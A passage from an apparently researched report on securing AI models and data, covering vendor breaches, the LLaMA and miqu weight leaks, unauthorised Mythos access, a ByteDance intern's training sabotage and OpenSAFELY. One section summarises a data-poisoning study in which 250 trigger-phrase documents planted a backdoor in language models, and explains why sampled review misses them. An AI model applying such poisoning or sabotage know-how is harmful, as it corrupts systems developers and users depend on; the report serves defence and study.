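| Short retention | How much a thief finds | None, until someone needs a deleted record | Less exposure, but weaker evidence in a dispute over pay |
| Audit rights | Careless habits that the client would not otherwise see | A few days of the vendor's time each year | Little, provided auditors don't read personal records |
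| Notice of breaches | The time a client spends unaware | None, unless the client then pauses work | An earlier warning, if the contract covers them too |

A separate workspace is probably the best place to start, since it limits the damage from a breach without changing the work itself. But it needs monitoring, because separation doesn't protect the data inside from an intruder with valid credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes an October 2026 incident at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Uber had built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks, and an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read driving-licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts. David recommends limiting both what a vendor's key can open and the networks from which it works, much like the allow-lists that Snowflake's customers lacked.

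He also recommends sending the vendor as little data as possible. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to records of its coding agents' work. Nobody had removed the credentials in those records, which led to a tampered software extension on Cursor's marketplace. A client can use software to search records for passwords before sending them, which adds minutes to a transfer.

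Splitting a grading task between two people, so that neither sees all the rules, is more expensive because both have to read the same material. Suppose a doctor needs six minutes to read a long medical answer, two to grade its accuracy and two to grade its tone. One doctor would take ten minutes to do the whole job, while two doctors grading one quality each would take sixteen paid minutes between them, or 60% more. The work may also get worse, because a doctor who sees only the rules on tone may not realise that they reward a soothing answer to an emergency. Feynman's technicians at Los Alamos worked much faster once they knew what their numbers were for, and graders may well be similar. Splitting seems worthwhile only for a client's few most revealing projects.

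Managed devices can help both workers and clients. If contractors do all their work on a remote desktop that the vendor controls, the vendor can record that desktop instead of the contractors' own computers, and the screenshots show only work. A contractor can still photograph the screen with a phone, so the arrangement prevents careless copying better than deliberate theft.

Identity documents need a shorter retention limit than screenshots. Once a vendor has checked a passport, it can often keep a note of the result and delete the image. A contractor who returns a year later may have to show the passport again, which takes a few minutes. A vendor must keep some records longer for tax or legal reasons, and a company facing lawsuits can't delete evidence, so the contract should list these exceptions.

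Clients benefit from an audit right only if they use it. An auditor who opened a few of Scale's project links while logged out would have found the problem in an afternoon. A client that relied on a certificate or questionnaire could easily have missed it.

Early notice of a breach lets a client cancel keys and stop sending new material, but the first reports are often wrong or incomplete. A client that insists on certainty will hear too late, so the contract should require a prompt warning followed by corrections. David also advises companies to practise cutting off a vendor. A client that has practised knows which keys to cancel and which projects will stall, and can pause for days instead of months. Contractors usually lose paid hours during a pause. A client could agree in advance to cover a week or two of their pay, which would make it easier to stop work on suspicion alone.

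## Meta and Mistral: weights that leaked from approved recipients

A data vendor sees a client's instructions and grading rules but rarely needs a copy of the client's model. Some other partners do receive the model, and neither Meta nor the French AI company Mistral could get its weights back after such a recipient leaked them. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download them. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had shared with early customers.

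### LLaMA's first week

In November 2022, Meta openly released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, but closed the public demonstration after three days because the model invented research papers and gave dangerous advice. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that this made Meta more cautious with LLaMA, so it asked researchers to apply for access.

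Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Meta argued that researchers' limited access to large models was holding back work on bias and false information. With a full copy of the model, a researcher could run any test, alter the model and examine its internals without going back to Meta.

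On 3 March someone posted the files on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, started the download, saw that it would take more than 16 hours and looked through the pieces that had already arrived. He found a working link to Meta's own server, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. Presser publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads.

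LLaMA came in four sizes with 118 billion weights in total, or about 236 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. At the 220 megabytes a second that Presser reported, all four would take about 18 minutes to download. An egress limit couldn't have helped, because Meta was intentionally sending out the files.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). Presser thought the leaker was an approved outsider, not a Meta employee. The link in the torrent is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

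Vetting can confirm that an applicant works at a university, but it reveals little about whether he will share a file. Suppose a company will accept a 5% chance that at least one of *N* recipients leaks the weights, and that they act independently. Each recipient's own chance of leaking can then be no higher than

1 − 0.95^(1/*N*).

With 10 recipients, that is about 1 in 195. With 1,000, it is about 1 in 19,500, and no application form could show that someone is that reliable.

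### Takedown requests and a letter from two senators

Meta asked websites to remove the model. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, Meta (2023) complained about Presser's repository, which held a script for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the complaint to all 403 repositories in that repository's network of copies. The takedown made the files a little harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

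The notice relied on copyright, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program calculates them. Even a valid claim works only against someone who can be found and made to comply. That included GitHub but few of the many strangers sharing the weights by torrent.

Meanwhile, the licence continued to restrict people who respected it. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that a Stanford team held back the weights of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA it had trained to follow instructions, while it consulted Meta. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to malicious people who looked for it. In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, Stella Biderman, who directed the research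 group EleutherAI, worried that ignoring good-faith conditions would make it harder for people to release things in future.

On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Their letter (US Senate, 2023) said Meta should have known that the model would spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it chose them and what safeguards it had used. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers query the model remotely or run it in a restricted environment on Meta's machines. The senators accepted that full copies allow kinds of testing that are difficult with closed systems.

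Some of the warnings that spring were dire, and one security researcher predicted waves of personalised spam. The harm from the leak is hard to judge because Meta itself released a better model to everyone four months later.

### Meta's turn to open release

Demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Goldman that people wrote in urging the company to release its next model openly, and executives debated this in weekly calls. On 18 July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use, with restrictions on companies that had more than 700 million monthly users.

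Meta (2023) said in its announcement that it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first model. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or eight person-years, and every applicant would have to wait. Open release removed that wait, and Meta also argued that it was safer because more people would find and fix the model's faults.

That choice suited Meta better than it would suit most of its rivals. Zuckerberg has pointed out that releasing models doesn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would the revenue of a company that sells access to them. A leak on the scale of LLaMA's would have let people run OpenAI's models without paying OpenAI for access.

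Meta has since become more selective about releasing weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as Meta's first model without open weights. Six months later it released a version that anyone can download, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Such a delay lets a company keep its newest weights private while they are most valuable and still give researchers full copies later.

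### Mistral's early customer

In late January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared online, and people who tried it suspected it came from Mistral. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most tests, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to the statement quoted by VentureBeat. He called miqu an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had trained it from Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Meta's open release saved Mistral time, and Mistral saved more by giving customers a copy they could run themselves.

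Mensch said the leaked file was "quantised (and watermarked)". Quantising rounds each weight to a shorter number so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Miqu had 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 at four bits. The rounding loses some precision, so people who downloaded miqu got a slightly worse model than Mistral's original. A watermark is a hidden mark in the file, but Mensch did not say how this one worked or whether Mistral had used it to identify the employee.

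### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer can hide a different mark in each copy it sends out. One way is to add a tiny amount, ε, to some weights and subtract it from others, following a secret pattern of plus and minus signs for each recipient. If a copy leaks, the developer:

1. subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones;
2. multiplies each difference by the matching sign in a recipient's pattern;
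3. adds up the results, and repeats this for every recipient.

For the recipient whose copy leaked, the marks all add up in the same direction. For everyone else they mostly cancel out. Suppose the pattern covers *n* weights and someone has since quantised the file, which shifts each weight by a random amount of typical size σ. The right recipient's total then exceeds the usual chance variation by a factor of about

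ε√*n* ÷ σ.

With a million marked weights, and rounding 100 times larger than the mark, the factor is 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10. Even among 100,000 innocent recipients, practically none would score that high by chance. If two recipients average their copies to blur the marks, each one's factor falls to about 5, which is still hard to explain as luck. Heavy retraining could damage the mark more, but it takes the leaker time and computing power.

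Watermarking a copy takes some computer time but doesn't delay the recipient. The watermark identifies the leaked copy but not necessarily the person who leaked it, because several people at a customer may have had access to that copy, as may anyone who had stolen their passwords. It also can't remove leaked files from the internet. Its main value is probably as a deterrent, which works only if recipients know about it. Miqu leaked despite its watermark, perhaps because the employee didn't know it was there or didn't care.

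LLaMA apparently had no such marks. An engineer told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and they matched, whereas copies marked for different people would differ. Meta may still have been able to trace the leak through the link in the torrent, if it made a separate link for each applicant, as Presser assumed. The company refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source.

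### Mythos: access without the file

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at cyberattacks for general release. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to the model the same day, partly because one of them worked for a contractor.

Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said that the group had used Mythos regularly since the announcement, though not for hacking. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The demonstration is good evidence that somebody got in, but it is less certain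 how.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the group obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the access by closing the login or disconnecting the vendor, an option Meta lost as soon as the first torrent finished downloading. It could also check the logs, if it kept them, to see what the group had asked. But Anthropic couldn't cut the group off until it knew about the access, and it seems to have learned of it from reporters. In two weeks, a skilled attacker could have used a model like Mythos to find many software flaws, and would still have had the answers after the account was closed.

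A model's answers can also help someone build a competing model. The Stanford team taught Alpaca to follow instructions by training LLaMA on answers from one of OpenAI's models, without having that model's weights. Training on answers usually produces a weaker copy than stealing the weights would, and a developer can slow it down by limiting how many questions each account may ask.

### Sharing a model without handing it over

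The arrangements in the table run from the most freedom for the recipient to the least.

| Arrangement | What the recipient can do | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Run, inspect and alter the model offline | Trace a marked copy, sue, and ask websites to remove it |
| Encrypted copy on the customer's machines | Run the model beside private data | Stop renewing the key |
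| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model with examples, then query the result | Screen the examples, close the account and withdraw the adapted model |
| Remote access | Send inputs and read outputs | Limit use, check the logs and close the account |

In hosted fine-tuning, the developer does the extra training on its own servers. A law firm could upload a few thousand of its past contracts and get a model that drafts in its house style. The firm would have to trust the developer with those contracts, and it couldn't take the adapted model to another supplier.

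Encrypted execution lets the firm keep its contracts on site. The developer sends encrypted weights, and the firm's processor sends back a signed report of the software it is running. If the software is the approved version, the developer releases a key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside memory that the firm's administrators can't read. The key can expire after a day or a month. RAND recommends similar hardware for developers' own servers. The hardware is a weaker defence on a customer's premises, because someone who owns the machine can open it and take as long as they like. Researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of protected chips. The firm also needs processors that support encrypted execution, and it may lose service if the key fails to renew.

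### What outsiders lose

Researchers who study how a model works lose the most from remote access, because they want to record the numbers inside the model as it answers, change some of them and see what happens. A developer can build an interface for this or run the researchers' code where the weights are stored, as the senators suggested, but each new kind of experiment may have to wait for the developer's engineers.

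Full copies also let outsiders correct the developer's mistakes. Many early users thought LLaMA was poor until Presser found that the settings in the code Meta released with it caused rambling answers. He changed the settings and got much better answers. Remote users could have made the same change if Meta had let them adjust those settings.

A remote model may change or disappear before anyone can repeat a published experiment. The developer can reduce this risk by promising to keep each version available for a few years. Critics are harder to reassure because the developer can read their tests and close their accounts. An agreement that protects safety testing would help, though the developer would still decide whether a critic had broken it.

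Customers have a similar worry about dependence. In The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’*, Mensch argues that companies should use open models to avoid it. Mistral sells products for doing so, but a customer that has built its business around one remote model is still in a poor position when the price rises.

One large advantage of remote access is that researchers don't need expensive hardware. Biderman told The Verge that most people couldn't run the largest LLaMA. Meta could have served many of its applicants better through an interface and kept full copies for those who needed to examine the weights. Some of them could probably have managed with the smallest of the four models, whose leak would have been much less serious.

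## ByteDance: an intern with write access to training runs

An insider with write access can damage the developer's own copy of a model, which a customer's leak would leave intact. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu for interfering with colleagues' training runs. Tian admits that he stopped another intern's programs, but he disputes how long this went on and why he did it.

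### The rumours and the lawsuit

ByteDance commented publicly in October 2024, after the story had spread on Chinese social media. Some posts claimed that the sabotage had hit more than 8,000 GPUs. Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* relayed rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called the claims exaggerated but gave no figure of its own. According to the statement quoted by Futurism, the intern had "maliciously interfered" with a research project's training but had not affected commercial projects or the company's large models.

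In a notice on 5 November, ByteDance told staff that the interference took place in June and July 2024 and that Tian had acted because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). Company insiders told the same outlet that ByteDance had at first left the matter to his university, but decided to sue because he kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern.

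ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) noted that a claim of that size against an intern is unusual. The sum is still far below the losses claimed online, which supports ByteDance's denial, but only weakly, because a company may see little point in suing a student for more than he could ever pay.

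The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages it sought, and refused to order an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg saw a ruling that also required Tian to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so that sum may already include the forfeited wages.

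By then he had raised almost $30 million for a new AI company at a $200 million valuation. 杨 (2026) reported in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* that he said on a podcast the attention had been good for business. The lawsuit seems no more likely than Linwei Ding's sentence to deter an ambitious engineer.

### Ten days, two months or four

Tian gave his side at length in that podcast, on 12 October 2026. Former colleagues quickly circulated a long written reply.

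| Account | Duration | What it affected | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's notice | June and July 2024 | A research project's training runs | Anger over the team's resources |
| Tian | About five times in roughly ten days | One intern's programs | That intern kept stopping other people's programs, and the team's leader did nothing |
| Former colleagues | About four months, with the first faults in March 2024 | An image generator trained on up to 100 GPUs, then a larger video generator | The target changed when ByteDance moved its GPUs to the video project |

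Tian rejects the word "poisoning". He says he had GPT write code that made the other intern's jobs stop or hang, and that he ran it manually each time. He told the podcast that he was not fighting over computing power, but he told Bloomberg that he had shut down the program to free computing power for other researchers. He may mean that he wanted none of it for himself.

The colleagues' account is more detailed, and three people signed it. 凤凰网科技 checked their public profiles and found that two of them were joint first authors on the video project. But the colleagues are also the injured party, and they wrote partly to warn Tian's investors. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when the outlet published them.

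According to Tian's colleagues, the team found the altered code by luck. On 30 July 2024, someone looking into a failed run noticed it on one machine, and the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal folder. ByteDance then withdrew his access quickly, as Tian himself says. But engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle had already spent months looking for the cause of the faults, and Tian, whom the team now blames, had sat in on some of their meetings.

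### What people can change on a shared cluster

A training cluster is a large group of machines that many people share. The machines usually read from common storage, because giving every researcher a copy of every dataset would be slow and expensive. If everyone can also write to that storage, one person's change reaches everyone else's next run.

The colleagues say this happened to the image generator. Its runs kept failing until its author downloaded a fresh copy of a public model the project relied on, according to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026). The team later concluded that somebody had altered the copy in the shared folder.

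Teams share code libraries for the same reason. A training program relies on dozens of them, and installing them once is quicker than having each person do it. But a change to a shared library can break a program whose own code hasn't changed, so its author can reread that code and find nothing wrong.

Some model files can also run code when a program loads them, including the pickle-based files in Microsoft's exposed account. A researcher who opens a colleague's checkpoint in such a format trusts everyone who could have written to that folder, usually without thinking about it. And researchers often have broad rights on the machines themselves, so that whoever is awake when a job hangs at night can log in and fix it.

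### 250 documents

The ByteDance allegations concern broken runs. A subtler attacker could leave the run working but teach the model something harmful, which may take very little write access. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study of data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. The study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.), tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents.

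Researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which paired a rare trigger phrase with nonsense. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

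A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so if the attacker had needed a fixed share of the text, 250 documents for the smallest model would have become more than 5,000 for the largest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. They don't know whether the result holds for models much larger than 13 billion weights, which was small even in 2025, or for behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. It is also unclear whether the hidden behaviour would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product.

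The hard part for an outsider is getting chosen documents past the developer's filters and into the training set. An insider who can write to the filtered data skips that step.

Reading samples of the data is a poor defence. The largest model in the study trained on about 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million is poisoned. The chance of finding at least one by reading 10,000 at random is

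1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 260,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

To have an even chance of finding a poisoned document, people would need to read about 720,000 documents. At ten seconds each, that takes 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. This assumes that they would recognise a poisoned document, which is easy if it contains nonsense but hard if it contains a false claim in a plausible paragraph.

### Why tampering comes to light late

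Stolen files sometimes turn up in public, as LLaMA did within about a week, and a large transfer may show in the network records. Tampering with a training run is harder to recognize because it usually looks like an ordinary fault. When a few of the many machines working on a job malfunction, the cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data, a poor setting or a mistake in the code. To rule out each one, the team has to run the job again and wait. If the fault comes and goes, a successful run doesn't prove that the last repair worked.

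Ordinary failures are common enough in large training runs to hide a good deal of sabotage. Meta's technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every three hours, mostly from hardware. Five deliberate stoppages in ten days would hardly stand out in a run of that size. If such faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 100 GPUs should have one only about every three weeks. Repeated crashes on a small job therefore deserve suspicion sooner, though accidental bugs are also common in research code.

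A planted behaviour can stay hidden even longer, because the model passes its usual tests until someone enters the trigger.

Egress limits don't prevent any of this, since no data has to leave. The amount that has to come in is also tiny, as the 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or less than two megabytes of text.

### Limiting who can write

Most people who use a shared dataset or model only need to read it. Administrators can make the shared folder read-only for them and give each person a private folder for changes. Reading takes no longer than before. Someone who wants to replace the shared copy has to ask its maintainer, which may take a day, but can work with their own version in the meantime. This probably gives the most protection for the least delay of all the measures here.

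Running programs need the same treatment. If Tian is right about the other intern, people on the team could stop one another's jobs, and at least two of them did. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, can allow only a job's owner or an administrator to stop it, and can cap how many chips each person holds. These limits would have removed much of Tian's stated grievance and one way of acting on it. But a stuck job may then hold its chips until its owner wakes up, so the scheduler also needs a rule for ending jobs that have stopped making progress.

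Code review, in which a second person reads each change before it enters the shared code, often takes hours or a day, but researchers can keep experimenting on their own copies while they wait. Review only covers submitted changes, though, and the colleagues say they found altered code on a machine, where nobody would have reviewed it. To close that gap, each job can start from a fresh copy of the approved software. If this adds three minutes per start, an engineer who restarts a program 20 times a day while debugging loses an hour, so it makes sense to exempt small test jobs that can't write to shared storage.

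### Signatures and file formats

Developers can use signatures to detect a changed file, much as Azure uses them to detect a changed link. The developer signs a fingerprint of the finished dataset or checkpoint with a secret key, and the training program checks the signature with a matching public key before loading the file. Changing even one document among 260 million makes the check fail. Anyone can have the public key, because it can't produce signatures.

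A machine that reads a gigabyte a second needs about 17 minutes to check a terabyte, and a hundred such machines splitting the work need ten seconds. For a public model like the one the image project used, the team could have compared the shared copy's fingerprint with the original's.

The signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If a dataset was poisoned before it was signed, or a tampered program produced the checkpoint, the signature will still be valid. The secret key also has to be kept from the people whose changes the signature is supposed to reveal. If every intern's jobs can sign files for the whole team, a saboteur among the interns can sign a file they have altered.

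Safer file formats address a narrower danger, that loading a model runs hidden code. Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, stores only the model's weights and a short description of their layout, not executable code. Converting an old file is a one-time job that takes minutes, though some older tools can't read the result. The format doesn't protect the weights from tampering, so the file still needs a signature.

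### Getting back to a clean copy

Because tampering may go unnoticed for weeks, a team needs old versions to return to. Suppose a run uses 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each, which comes to $48,000 a day. If someone corrupts the data, the team loses a day's work if it notices the next day, but about $2.9 million of computing if it notices after 60 days. It loses more if it has no checkpoint from before the change and must start again.

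Keeping a one-terabyte checkpoint from each of those 60 days takes 60 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, that costs $1,200 a month, a tiny fraction of what the run costs. Versioning datasets costs even less if the storage system saves only the parts that change, and neither practice slows researchers down.

Each old checkpoint is another copy that a thief could steal, so very few people should have access to the archive. The archive should also block deletions for a set period, or a saboteur could erase the clean versions first. That rule is a problem if the data includes personal records that the company may have to erase on request.

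The team also has to identify the last clean version. For that it needs logs of who changed each file and which runs used it, stored on a separate system where the cluster's users can't edit them. A log kept on the machine itself is much weaker evidence if the suspect had administrator rights there. Logging adds almost no delay and can prevent a lot of unnecessary retraining. If a team learns in July that someone altered a shared file in March, it can use the log to find which models to retrain. Without the log, it has to retrain everything since March or hope that the models it keeps are sound.

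## OpenSAFELY and Foresight: working on health records without taking a copy

Researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying the medical records of patients in England, can't open the records, whereas ByteDance's researchers could log in to shared machines and change the files on them. OpenSAFELY's users write a program, the platform runs it where the records are stored, and they get back totals and averages. Doctors' organisations supported this design. In 2025 the same organisations objected to Foresight, an AI model that researchers had trained on patient records inside a different secure system. NHS England, which runs the health service, paused the work.

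### Sending the code to the records

General practitioners (GPs) hold the most complete health records for most people, and two companies, TPP and Optum, supply the main systems that store them. Earlier plans to gather GP records centrally and send copies elsewhere caused such alarm that 3 million people opted out, according to the *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* from the Bennett Institute, the University of Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY.

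OpenSAFELY leaves the records in the data centres that already hold them. A researcher works in five steps:

1. She writes code that defines the patients and the facts she needs, such as everyone over 50 with diabetes and their last blood pressure reading.
2. On her own computer, OpenSAFELY generates dummy records with the same columns as the real ones but random contents. She uses them to find errors in her code.
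3. She submits the finished code, and the platform runs it on the real records.
4. She looks at the resulting tables and charts in Airlock, a viewing tool inside the secure zone, and asks to release the ones she wants.
5. Trained checkers look for anything that might identify a patient or that falls outside the approved project. They release what passes.

The platform also publishes every line of code that researchers run on real data, as the Bennett Institute's *How OpenSAFELY makes reproducible research easier* (2024) describes. If a researcher tries twenty versions of an analysis and reports only the one that worked, patients, journalists and rival scientists can see the other nineteen. The drawback is that competitors may see what she is working on before she publishes.

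The design makes a stolen login much less useful to a thief. The thieves who bought Snowflake customers' passwords could copy whole tables, but a thief with a researcher's OpenSAFELY login would find only dummy records on the researcher's laptop, and any code the thief submitted would appear publicly under the researcher's name.

### The first study

In spring 2020 a team from Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine used OpenSAFELY to find out who was most likely to die of Covid-19. After two ethics committees approved the study, the team's code selected adults registered with practices that used TPP's system and linked their histories to the national register of deaths. It then compared people who differed in one characteristic while adjusting for the others.

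The team posted its first results on 7 May 2020, just over six weeks after the first lockdown began. The full paper, by Williamson, Walker and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in July as *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY*. It covered 17,278,392 adults, of whom 10,926 had died of Covid-19. Men died at 1.59 times the rate of women. Black and South Asian people died at nearly one and a half times the rate of white people, even after the team allowed for deprivation and other illnesses.

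This was very fast for a study of 17 million people, and it is good evidence that researchers can do urgent work without holding the data. It is weaker evidence about how long such work takes in normal times, because the government had issued emergency notices that let the NHS use patient records for Covid.

By late 2024 the platform covered 58 million patient records, and researchers had published 86 papers from 181 projects. A year later, NHS England's patient leaflet *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* (2025) reported 200 approved Covid projects and over 90 papers.

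### Waiting for permission in 2026

OpenSAFELY opened to research on subjects other than Covid in February 2026, almost six years after its first results. The software had been ready for most of that time, but the legal permission covered only Covid. GP practices had to agree to take part in the wider service, and by January more than 80% had done so, according to oversight board minutes published by OpenSAFELY (2026). A study that leaves out up to a fifth of practices may give misleading results if patients at those practices differ from the rest.

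Applicants need a study protocol and, for research, approval from an ethics committee. The Bennett Institute then checks that the project is complete and feasible, and NHS England decides. OpenSAFELY announced that the first round would close on 30 April and that every applicant would have an answer by 31 May.

One application, from the University of Nottingham, was to study how best to use a stool test that helps doctors find bowel cancer early. An advisory group that includes a GP representative supported it on 11 August, according to NHS England's *PAG minutes 11 August 2026*. If Nottingham applied in the first round, as its reference number suggests, it waited at least 103 days after the deadline for that support. The 2020 study took less than half that time from the first lockdown to the first results.

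A team could write much of its code while it waits for NHS England to approve its application. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non-COVID research from today* (2026) says that anyone can practise with the tools and dummy data even before applying.

Researchers also pay a fee, which NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY analytics platform* sets at £25,000 for 2026–27. This includes £1,431 for the application and £15,000 for use of the system, with the rest covering data preparation and administration. NHS England calls this an interim arrangement while it works out the real cost. The fee is small for a large grant but could rule out a doctoral student. The legal directions behind the wider service expire on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends them, so a team planning a three-year study can't yet be sure of finishing it.

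### Checking what leaves

Even a table of totals can identify someone. Suppose one table shows 214 people with HIV in a district, and a second table, which leaves out everyone over 90, shows 213. Subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one person over 90 has HIV, and a neighbour might guess who. If the researcher rounds both figures to the nearest five, both tables show 215 and the subtraction reveals nothing. A checker has to consider tables together, including those that other studies have already published.

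Checking outputs takes skilled people. OpenSAFELY's checkers have to go through a programme at the University of the West of England, according to RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023). *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes the work as often costly and cites a warning that secure environments were already short of staff for it. As the researcher works, the toolkit tests each table against standard rules and flags the risky ones, but a person still makes the decision.

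Some invented figures give an idea of the load. If 50 active projects each request two releases a month, and two checkers spend an hour each on every request, the checking takes

50 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 200 hours a month,

or slightly more than one full-time job. That is cheap for a national service, though with so few checkers a single illness could hold up every project. The delay also does less harm than a wait for data would, because the researcher can already see her results in Airlock and can carry on working. She just can't put them in a paper or show them to a colleague outside the project. The Bennett Institute (2025) notes that many outputs never leave at all.

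### What dummy records hide

Random dummy records are good for finding a misspelt column name, but much worse at preparing a researcher for errors in real records. A nurse may have typed a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or a practice may have entered the same diagnosis three times. Real records can also be incomplete. In the 2020 study, about a quarter of patients had no ethnicity recorded. Code that dropped incomplete records without warning would have run normally on complete dummy data, then excluded those patients from the real analysis.

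Someone raised this at the 2023 community meeting, pointing out that researchers need to look at individual events to judge data quality. The OpenSAFELY team agreed that the data is messy and said the platform relies on curated lists of medical codes. These lists help with the many ways doctors can record the same illness, but not with errors such as a patient's weight being entered incorrectly.

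A researcher can also run a first program that only counts gaps and impossible values, or supply her own dummy tables with known faults. Both take time, and she can only plant faults she has thought of. OpenSAFELY therefore seems best suited to questions a researcher can state precisely in advance.

### Foresight's training run

Foresight is built like a chatbot's language model but trained on medical histories instead of text. Researchers at University College London and King's College London turned each patient's record into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, operations, medicines and so on, with markers for age and date. They trained the model to predict the next item in the sequence. They can estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack by generating many possible futures for that patient and counting how many include one.

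The Foresight team worked in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, where approved researchers can use de-identified records but can't take them away. The NHS has removed names and addresses from these records. The team still had closer contact with the data than OpenSAFELY's users have. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered 57 million people and over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. A poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, *Foresight-SDE*, reports 51 million people and 13 billion events. The difference may come from how the team filtered the records at different stages.

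The team first needed a cluster of several GPUs in the secure environment that held the data. It had never had one, so Amazon Web Services and the data company Databricks helped to set one up. According to slides by Ellershaw (2025), *Foresight*, the model has 243 million weights and trained on eight GPUs in four days, or 768 GPU-hours. Meta used roughly 27,000 times as many GPU-hours in 54 days of training Llama 3. A secure environment can handle a small specialist model, but a hospital system that wanted to train something much larger would have to put a data centre where its records are held or send the records elsewhere.

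### Why the weights stayed inside

A language model can memorise parts of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were word-for-word copies of training text, some of which contained real people's contact details. A few of the copied passages each appeared in only one training document.

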